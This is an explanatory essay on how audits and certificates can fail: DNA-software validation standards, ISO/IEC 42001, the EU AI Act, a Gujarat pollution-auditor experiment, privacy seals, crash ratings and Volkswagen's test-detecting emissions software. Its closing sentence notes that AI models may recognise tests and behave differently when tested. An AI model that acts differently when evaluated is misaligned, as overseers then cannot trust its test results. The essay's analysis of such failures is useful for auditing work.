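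The laboratories also seldom said in advance what performance they would accept. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly linked up to 1.3% of non-contributors to a sample and missed up to 16% of true contributors, and the laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected". A defence lawyer might consider 1.3% far too high, but the report set no limit to judge it against. Nor did any report justify its sample sizes. Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures for these errors and New York's 2021 study tested 40. Even if the software made no errors on any of them, the calculation used for Ontario's medical scribes shows that it could still fail on up to 16% of mixtures after 17 tests, and 7% after 40. To see how much the ratio varies when the software analyses the same data repeatedly, Maryland used a single four-person sample, while New York used eight samples with two to five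 contributors.

No laboratory responded to the software's errors by restricting the kinds of sample on which analysts could use it. New York's first report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix", and Colorado's told analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like those that had produced false negatives. Some laboratories decided to call any ratio within a middle band, such as 0.001 to 1,000, inconclusive. This filters out errors within that band, but a false positive with a ratio of a million would still go to court. The reports also lack details that an outsider would need to propose limits on the software's use. They typically described the proportions of DNA from each person in the test samples as "varying" without giving the range, and New York's first report plotted the ratios for non-contributors but did not list their values.

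### How the wording permits these gaps

The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (ASB 018, 2020) defines validation partly as showing that a process meets its "predetermined specifications", but it does not require laboratories to write any specifications down. It also says that validation should determine the system's "limitations", but it does not define the word or require laboratories to turn limitations into restrictions on use. The factsheet, which is not binding, explains that limitations should mark out a usable range of DNA profiles.

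The verbs in the requirements are just as loose. Laboratories must "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, and "consider" the effect of overestimating or underestimating the number of contributors. A laboratory can consider that effect without measuring how many errors it causes. Palm Beach addressed precision by suggesting that its earlier tests of an older version and its other experiments on the new one were enough.

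ASB 018 lists performance and the analyst's inputs as separate requirements, so a laboratory can also satisfy each in isolation. It can measure error rates using the true number of contributors, then change that number for a few samples and note whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. This meets both requirements, but the laboratory still does not know its error rate when analysts choose the number. The standard's definitions contribute to this problem because they describe a probabilistic genotyping system as software, or software and hardware, and leave out the person operating it.

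### How far five reports can take the argument

Three of the five reports predate ASB 018, and New York's 2021 report does not mention it. Only Maryland's 2024 report claims compliance. "Compliant" therefore means that a lenient reader could conclude that the report meets the standard, though an accreditation assessor might be stricter. Jin and colleagues read the standard leniently on purpose, to find out how little it could require. They also had to infer its goals, because the drafters never listed them.

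The five reports do not represent the field. The researchers expect about 100 to exist for STRmix alone, and the five share much of their structure because the developer supplies a template. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software, and one of them, Nathaniel Adams, was a defence witness against TrueAllele in the Anderson case. This experience helps explain why they knew where to look, but it is also a reason to want someone with no stake in the litigation to repeat the study. The study did not examine whether any laboratory's evidence led to a wrongful conviction.

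Jin and colleagues suggest that ASB 018 largely approved what laboratories already did, because reports written before the standard could satisfy it. This conclusion depends on their permissive reading of the standard, and there is a little evidence against it. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* shows that state police laboratories in Texas had implemented only part of the standard in October 2023 and did not record full implementation until May 2025. The provisions they had not yet met concerned documentation, so the standard apparently did require extra work, though it was clerical.

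### Why the drafters wanted flexibility

Before publication, a commenter on the draft warned that laboratories could do studies that satisfied the standard but were "wholly inadequate". The AAFS Standards Board set the comment aside as non-actionable because it gave no specifics. The board's rules required each commenter to propose a change.

Another commenter asked for a minimum number of samples, or a rule for how a laboratory must decide that it has tested enough. The drafters replied that no single minimum would work, because laboratories use different DNA tests and handle different cases. A laboratory might test a few four-person mixtures just to decide that it will not interpret such samples, while one that plans to interpret them needs to test many more. This is a good argument against a universal number, but it doesn't rule out the commenter's alternative, under which each laboratory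 would set its own number and defend it. The published standard includes neither a minimum number nor a rule for setting one.

When a commenter on the draft standard asked for mandatory testing with different numbers of contributors, the AAFS Standards Board changed "should" to "shall", but the revised wording only requires laboratories to "consider" the effect. The Board refused to make the standard apply retroactively and ruled comparisons between rival programs and disclosure of source code out of scope.

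Jin and colleagues' recommendations would keep much of the flexibility the drafters wanted. They advise the writers of standards to state the intended result of each stage of an audit, then ask what is the least someone could do and still comply. The requirements should specify who does the work, the minimum they must do and which preliminary steps they must record. For ASB 018, that could mean a laboratory chooses its own acceptable error rate but writes it down before testing, has its own analysts estimate the number of contributors, reports errors for each type of sample, and does not use the software on types that fail. Jin and colleagues also want defence lawyers and independent scientists to help write the standard, because laboratories prefer requirements that fit their existing practice.

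A revision of ASB 018 is under way. OSAC (2025), the US body that coordinates forensic standards, announced that the revision would include developing and verifying a laboratory's protocol for casework. The tests could then include the analyst, if the drafters use more binding language.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ASB 018 at least requires a laboratory to run the software, whereas many AI standards cover only how a company organises its work. These standards set process requirements, which specify the steps an organisation must take, rather than outcome requirements, which specify what its product must achieve. "Assess the risk of errors in medical notes" is a process requirement, and "record the wrong drug in no more than one note in 10,000" is an outcome requirement.

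ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, consists of process requirements for the management systems of organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation must write an AI policy, give named people responsibility, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, and keep records. It must compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify any that it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what has gone wrong. To certify the organisation, an outside body examines documents, interviews staff and samples records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

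The certificate covers the management system, within a scope that the organisation defines. Under one of the controls, the organisation defines and documents how it will verify and validate its AI systems, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and does not require the certifier to test a model. Suppose the maker of a medical scribe finds that its product omits one drug allergy in 50, records the risk, has the responsible manager accept it and reviews the decision each year. An auditor could challenge a weak risk assessment, but the error rate itself would not breach the standard. The certificate is therefore not evidence that the scribe's notes are accurate, and a vendor that encourages hospitals to treat it as such is audit washing.

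Certifying the process is still useful. A developer may update a model every few weeks, so test results can soon be out of date, but a working procedure for retesting applies to each new version. The same requirements can also apply to a bank and a hospital, even though a single error rate wouldn't make sense for both. A company with good records and a named person in charge can more easily act on a fault once somebody finds it. A certificate is fair evidence that such arrangements exist, and a buyer can ask to see the test results they produced.

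### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes both process and outcome requirements legally binding. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve certain purposes, such as screening job applicants, deciding who receives public benefits or helping police evaluate the reliability of evidence. AI that acts as a safety component in some regulated products is also high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

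For most of the listed purposes, the provider assesses itself. Under the procedure the Act calls internal control, it verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its own technical documentation and checks that its development process matches that documentation. No outside body has to examine the system, so a vendor of hiring software can complete the European assessment without the independent auditor that New York's Local Law 144 requires, although the European requirements cover far more than bias ratios. But for some biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, an outside organisation must assess the system if the provider has not fully applied the relevant official standards. AI in a regulated product generally goes through that product's existing approval procedure, which often involves an outside assessor.

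On paper, the Act avoids one of ASB 018's main omissions, because Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand. Article 15 requires them to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A provider that followed these articles could not run its tests first and then declare the results "as expected". But the provider chooses the thresholds, which need only be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, and under internal control it also judges whether they are. The assessment checks whether the provider can document a case for compliance and includes no independent search for failures the provider did not foresee. Such a search may come later, since providers must monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents, and national authorities can demand documents and order tests. The authorities can also impose fines of up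 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The Act leaves the practical meaning of words such as "appropriate" largely to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. This gives a small company a definite way to comply, but it also makes bad drafting more harmful. If a harmonised standard required providers only to "consider" foreseeable misuse, a provider could do very little and still be presumed to comply. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not confer this presumption. That standard is organised around the company's own risks and objectives,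 while the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of the people a product affects. European drafters have been writing a separate quality-management standard for the Act.

Slow progress on the standards was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the high-risk rules. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. The duties for listed purposes now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Most systems already on sale by the relevant date will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so older products may escape the new requirements, as with ASB 018. Until the rules apply, nobody can compare completed assessments under the European law with its aims, as Jin and colleagues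 did for DNA software.

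## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: a field experiment in Gujarat

New York employers choose and pay the auditors who examine their hiring software. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and economists checked those auditors' work by sampling the same chimneys and drains a few days later. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors had reported many dirty factories as clean, and that they became far more truthful when the factories no longer hired them.

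### An audit for less than the cost of the readings

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Each year, every plant in the study had to hire a certified private firm to audit it. The firm's staff visited in three seasons, sampled the waste water and boiler gases, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

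Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants said they paid 24,000 on average, and both plants and auditors said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (then about $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

One would expect low prices from auditor shopping, in which a firm looks for an auditor who will write the report it wants. An auditor in such a market gains from a reputation for leniency, and can also save the cost of laboratory work if the two sides have agreed on the result in advance. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry had gone to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

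### Four changes at once

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other half, the control group, kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In these back-checks, they measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, using the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.

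In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings,

then averaged the scores for water and for air, and averaged those two figures. A perfect match gives zero, and a negative score means that the auditor reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The formula has a weakness, because a reading that is too high for one pollutant can cancel one that is too low for another. To exploit this, however, an auditor would need a fair idea of the true readings.

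An auditor who invents readings at many plants is likely to be back-checked at least once, even if each plant has only a one-in-five chance of a second visit. For ten plants with independent 20% chances, the probability that none is revisited is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A single mismatch would prove little, since a factory's emissions vary from week to week, but the weather or the production schedule cannot explain readings that are too low at plant after plant.

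### What the second measurement found

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges back-check some control plants too, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The auditors had reported that 7% of control plants were over the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from the boiler), while the back-checks found that 59% were. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

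The back-checks did not find the cluster of readings just under the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if plants were cleaning up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants could already meet it. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who lies to protect a client has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors had probably written down a passing number without measuring anything.

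Across all pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings at control plants were within the limit, but the auditors reported about 85%. They therefore falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant. At the treated plants, that share was about 5%, a reduction of roughly 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the auditors still placed 39% of treated plants just below the particulate limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

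The treated plants also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, because a few control plants were exceptionally dirty. Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

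Yet the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. An official who followed only the compliance rate would have missed the benefit, which came from the dirtiest plants. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

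### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported differently in each. There were 9 such firms out of 42 in 2009 and 15 out of 34 in 2010, and a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a treated plant than at a control plant. These firms could evidently measure pollution and report it, and did so more often when the plant was not their customer. This suggests that the new system did more than attract honest firms. If that were all it did, the improvement would disappear once the system covered every plant and the dishonest firms came back in. The comparison also counts against the idea that extra income alone made the firms more careful, since they could have spent it on better work at all their plants.

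When the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's to allow for real differences in pollution, the comparison within firms pointed the same way but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). This comparison uses far fewer readings because it needs back-checks from both groups.

Nobody can tell from the experiment which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all four and there were too few plants to test each one separately. The changes probably depend on each other. With flat pay alone, a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor or pay one on the side. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard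 deviations relative to the control group when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. A government that adopted only the cheapest of the four changes could not cite this experiment as evidence that that change would work.

### What Gujarat did next

Gujarat adopted most of the package. 3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped fund the study, reports that the regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 cited the findings and introduced random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts. 3ie does not list an accuracy bonus among the changes. The regulator was still allotting auditors at random in April 2020, according to an order summarised by the compliance firm Simpliance in *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

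Other Indian authorities have adopted parts of the idea. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempted some plants from routine inspection if they submitted an audit by an auditor whom the board picks at random and pays. It charges the larger of these plants a fixed 25,000 rupees a year, so industry contributes to the cost without any plant bargaining with its auditor. National rules issued in August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

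Adoption does not show that the gains lasted. The experiment covered two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Who volunteers for a certificate

Gujarat's audits were compulsory. When certification is voluntary, a different problem, called adverse selection, can arise even if the certifier is honest. Untrustworthy firms may want the certificate most, because they have the most to gain from looking trustworthy. Insurance has the same problem, since people who expect to make a claim are keener to buy a policy.

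Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for it among websites that displayed privacy seals. By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(seal | trustworthy site) > P(seal | untrustworthy site).

To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of two seal programmes.

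Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known programme, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. In terms of the inequality, about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the seal and 0.17% of trustworthy ones did, so a visitor who saw it should have become slightly more wary. BBBOnLine, a rival that examined applicants more closely and required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, had 3 untrustworthy sites among 287, or 1%. That rate was lower than the average site's, but with so few members the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's closer checks also made it slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

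One objection is that sites with downloads and sign-up forms have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and may also be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman repeated the analysis on such sites alone, and TRUSTe's members still did worse, though by a smaller margin. A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor did not test what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's requirements concerned privacy, so a site could meet them and still send its users excessive email. Edelman replied that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither claim is evidence of how its members compared with other sites.

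The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, later brought a complaint against TRUSTe, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*. It alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify members every year but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved in March 2015, required TRUSTe to pay $200,000 and stop misrepresenting its certification process. The case supports Edelman's view that TRUSTe checked its members too little, but the FTC did not examine whether those members were worse than other sites.

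### Measuring an AI system a second time

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could repeat the same measurement in the same way soon afterwards. Some AI audits are even easier to repeat, because a second auditor can test the original data again but can't re-measure a factory's past emissions. A bias auditor calculates impact ratios from a fixed set of records, so a second auditor can recalculate them exactly. A laboratory can run the same DNA profiles through the same version of its software. If a vendor keeps an old version of a medical scribe, a tester can replay the original recordings through it.

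However, a back-check of this kind tests whether the auditor did the work honestly, but not whether the method is sound. A second auditor who recalculated the ratios from New York's randomly generated scores would have confirmed the published figures. Gujarat's method suited its purpose because the regulator wants to know the soot concentration itself.

Open-ended searches for failures are much harder to back-check. Suppose two equally competent and honest teams, working independently, each have a 40% chance of finding a certain fault in an AI model. Their reports will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), so disagreement is poor evidence that either team was careless or corrupt. If pay depended on agreement, as in Gujarat's second year, testers would have a reason to avoid unusual lines of attack. A regulator could instead have the second team try to reproduce each fault the first reported.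 That would expose invented faults but not a team that had barely looked, and a team paid by the developer is more likely to be tempted to look too little than to invent faults. To detect a inadequate search, the regulator would need records of what the team tried, or would have to plant faults beforehand.

Random assignment and central payment do not depend on a repeatable measurement, so they might carry over to AI audits more easily. But Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as the auditor of a complex AI system probably would. The plants cleaned up because they feared the regulator. New York's employers have less to fear from a low impact ratio, so even with more honest audits, they would have less reason to change their software than the plants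 had to clean up.

Edelman's finding applies most directly to voluntary AI certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, if buyers treat them as a general sign of quality and certifiers check too little. It does not show that certified AI companies are worse than others, and BBBOnLine's results suggest that stricter entry checks can prevent the problem. A fair test would need an independent measure of quality, like the one SiteAdvisor provided for websites. Researchers could test AI medical scribes by giving certified and uncertified products the same unseen recordings and comparing their errors. The comparison would be harder for the most capable general-purpose models, because a more powerful model may have more ways to fail and also give its developer more reason to invite outside testers.

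## Car crash ratings and diesel emissions tests

Researchers can check car crash ratings against the harm they are meant to reduce, because the US government records every fatal crash on public roads. Researchers have no such record for checking AI certificates. Diesel emissions tests were as public as the crash tests, yet for years Volkswagen sold cars that passed them but emitted many times the legal limit in ordinary driving.

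### Crash ratings and deaths on the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit organisation funded by American car insurers, began rating cars in 1995. Its first test imitated a head-on collision at 40 miles per hour in which two cars overlap by 40% of their width. Engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the cabin and what happens to a dummy in the driver's seat, then rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. No law requires a good rating, but carmakers want one, so they design their cars to do well in the test.

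IIHS added a side-impact test in 2003 and a roof-strength test in 2009. In 2012 it added the small-overlap test, in which a barrier strikes only the outer 25% of the car's front, on the driver's side. It had investigated crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the first test, and about a quarter of the frontal crashes had a small overlap. Such crashes mostly bypass the structure that absorbs the force of a wider impact.

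Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated how many people would have died if the share of cars with good ratings had never risen. For each test, they calculated

E = 1 − (death rate in cars rated good / death rate in other rated cars)

lives saved in a year = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G).

D is the number of deaths that year in the kind of crash the test represents. G is the share of rated cars with a good rating, and G₀ is that share when the count began. Suppose 1,000 people die, E is 0.2, and the share of cars with a good rating has risen from 10% to 90%. If no car had a good rating, there would have been 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.18), or about 1,220, deaths. If the share had stayed at 10%, there would have been about 1,195, so the improvement saved about 195 lives.

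The estimated total for 1999 to 2024 is 48,352 lives saved, including 24,920 from the first frontal test and 18,224 from the side test. IIHS staff wrote the study about their own programme, and it is still a preprint. They tried to separate the effect of the ratings from that of other improvements by comparing only cars with frontal airbags and, from certain model years, side airbags and stability control. They also adjusted for seat-belt use, but not for the driver's age or sex or the car's weight. So if careful drivers prefer well-rated cars, the formula counts lives saved by their caution as lives saved by the test.

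This probably inflates the figure for the small-overlap test. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, did make those adjustments and found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Schumacher and colleagues put the benefit at 20% for people wearing belts and 25% for those without, even though they compared cars rated good with all the others, including those rated acceptable, which should make the difference smaller. But federal data do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the 12% is an average over all frontal crashes, and the benefit in small-overlap crashes is likely to be larger.

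The evidence for the older tests is stronger. An earlier study of side crashes, cited by Schumacher and colleagues, found that drivers of cars rated good had a 70% lower risk of death than drivers of cars rated poor. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) examined collisions between two vehicles of the same type, one rated good and the other poor. In head-on collisions, the odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of the vehicle rated good, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 91%. Across all crashes, the estimate was 34%, and the interval included zero. The total of 48,352 is therefore rough, but better ratings do go with a lower risk of death.

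### The side the barrier did not hit

Between the start of the small-overlap test and June 2016, 13 automakers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on that side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened.

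When engineers removed the bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue looked different on the left and right. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the barrier still pushed much further into the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal only on the driver's side, a difference nobody could see from outside.

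IIHS also ran the older, 40% overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4, and the car earned a good rating. IIHS attributed this to many models being sold worldwide, including in countries that drive on the left and run that test on the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test. The RAV4 is a clear example of Goodhart's law because it was strong on both sides in the 40% overlap test but weak in small-overlap crashes on the passenger's side, which were not normally tested.

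IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles sooner, so they had not cheated by doing so. The advice was sensible because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. Some of the difference between the two sides may also arise because the structure that holds the steering wheel and pedals braces the driver's side. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good rating had no way of knowing that it covered only the driver's seat.

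IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award for 2018. In the first group, ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, though the different vehicle types prevent a clean before-and-after comparison. By 2023 almost every vehicle tested did well on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

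There is weaker evidence that this has saved many passengers. Schumacher and colleagues attribute only 185 saved lives to the passenger-side test and estimate a 3% benefit for people wearing belts. No published study has measured the test's effect while adjusting for the driver and the car. The small number is unsurprising, since the test is recent and the passenger seat is often empty.

### A driving cycle that software could recognise

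A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car in the United States, and it submits laboratory test results to get one. The car is driven on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds, called a driving cycle, while instruments collect the exhaust. The main American cycle, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres per hour, with the car idling for a fifth of the time. Its designers based it on a real route through Los Angeles. Other cycles include hard acceleration and the use of air conditioning.

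In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted how it had beaten these tests. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, and their supervisors realised that it could not attract enough buyers and also meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases. The engineers wrote software that recognised the standard test cycles. When it detected one, the car ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise the car ran in a mode that greatly reduced its emissions controls. In larger engines from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, similar software used less of the urea solution that removes NOx, so the cars could have a smaller urea tank and more luggage space.

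In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test. To improve detection, the software would also check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. A senior supervisor approved the change in 2013. Volkswagen then installed it in cars already on the road and told customers that the update was an improvement.

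### What the road measurements showed

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the team put portable analysers in three cars and drove them over five routes in California, on motorways, in cities and up and down a mountain. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile (about 0.043 per kilometre). One car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third was at or below the limit on every route except the mountain one, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

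The two dirtiest cars were also tested on FTP-75 in a Californian government laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, about half and just over a third of the limit. Engines emit more NOx just after a cold start, but the laboratory cycle included a cold start and the road tests began with the engine warm, so cold starts could not explain the higher emissions on the road.

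One of the five routes was essentially the Los Angeles route on which the laboratory cycle was based, with small changes where the roads had changed. The first car emitted at least 15 times the limit on every route, including this one. The mountain results suggest that FTP-75 was also too unlike real driving. But a more realistic schedule of speeds would not have been enough for the two dirtiest cars, because engineers could have programmed their software to recognize that schedule as well.

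Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars or identify a cause, and they warned against generalising from three vehicles. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified two of them as Volkswagens. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year. According to the Justice Department, supervisors offered explanations and supposed fixes during that time while hiding the software. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of the diesel cars in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

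### Europe moves the test onto the road

European researchers had seen a similar gap earlier. Thompson and colleagues cite work by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found diesel cars emitting, on average, four to seven times the NOx limit on certain road routes. The Commission set up a working group, which favoured road tests with portable analysers and laboratory cycles generated at random so that nobody could know them in advance. Members of that group supplied most of the European data for ICCT (2014), which covered 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres.

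The EU's Real Driving Emissions test, which took effect in stages from 2017, measures a car's emissions on the road. The car carries an analyser through town, country and motorway traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. The exact trip varies and the steering wheel moves as in normal driving, so software cannot detect the test from a known sequence of speeds or a still steering wheel. But the rules set bounds on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a maker can still tune a car to be clean inside those bounds and dirtier outside them. The rules also allowed higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory. At first a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, and later versions cut this allowance.

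A later ICCT analysis of diesel cars built before the road test was introduced found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. ICCT used "suspicious" for levels that indicated a likely prohibited defeat device (equipment or software that weakens emissions controls outside testing). The results suggest that Volkswagen was far from alone, but ICCT set the threshold itself, and emissions levels don't prove what the software did. Because every car in the analysis predates the road test, the figures measure the problem the test was meant to solve, not how much of it remains in newer cars.

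### In defence of a known test

The record of IIHS is a strong argument for regulators to keep publishing their tests. A maker designs a car's frame long before the first customer drives it, and it can justify the cost of stronger steel far more easily if it knows which crash the steel must withstand. Makers can also run the published tests themselves. For the passenger-side test, IIHS even accepts a maker's own video and data if the car already has a good driver's-side rating, and it occasionally runs audit tests, much as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

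Buyers also benefit, because they can compare cars that hit the same barrier, as Ontario could compare its scribes. A fixed test can also become a legal minimum. IIHS ended its roof-strength test in 2022 because virtually every vehicle was passing and federal standards by then required something similar, as IIHS (2026) and Schumacher and colleagues explain.

An open-ended investigation offers none of this, and its result depends heavily on who carries it out. Thompson and colleagues drove the second car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed within it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour. A less thorough team might have measured only those stretches and concluded that the car complied. Such an investigation also has no obvious stopping point. After five routes, the team could have tried a sixth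 in the snow, and a maker whose car had passed all five would not have known when it was allowed to sell the car.

The road study also relied on the laboratory test, because a reading of 0.65 grams per kilometre means little by itself. It became a scandal because the legal limit was 0.043 and the same car had met that limit in the laboratory.

### When a fixed test can be trusted

A crash test has the advantage of physically resembling a real crash. A car hits a barrier much as it would hit a tree, and the steel that protects the dummy is still there when the customer drives away. Volkswagen's diesel cars also kept their emissions controls after testing, but software turned those controls down on the road. Testers therefore need both a test that resembles the real event and a product that behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. They cannot assume the second condition holds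 for software, including AI models that can recognise tests.

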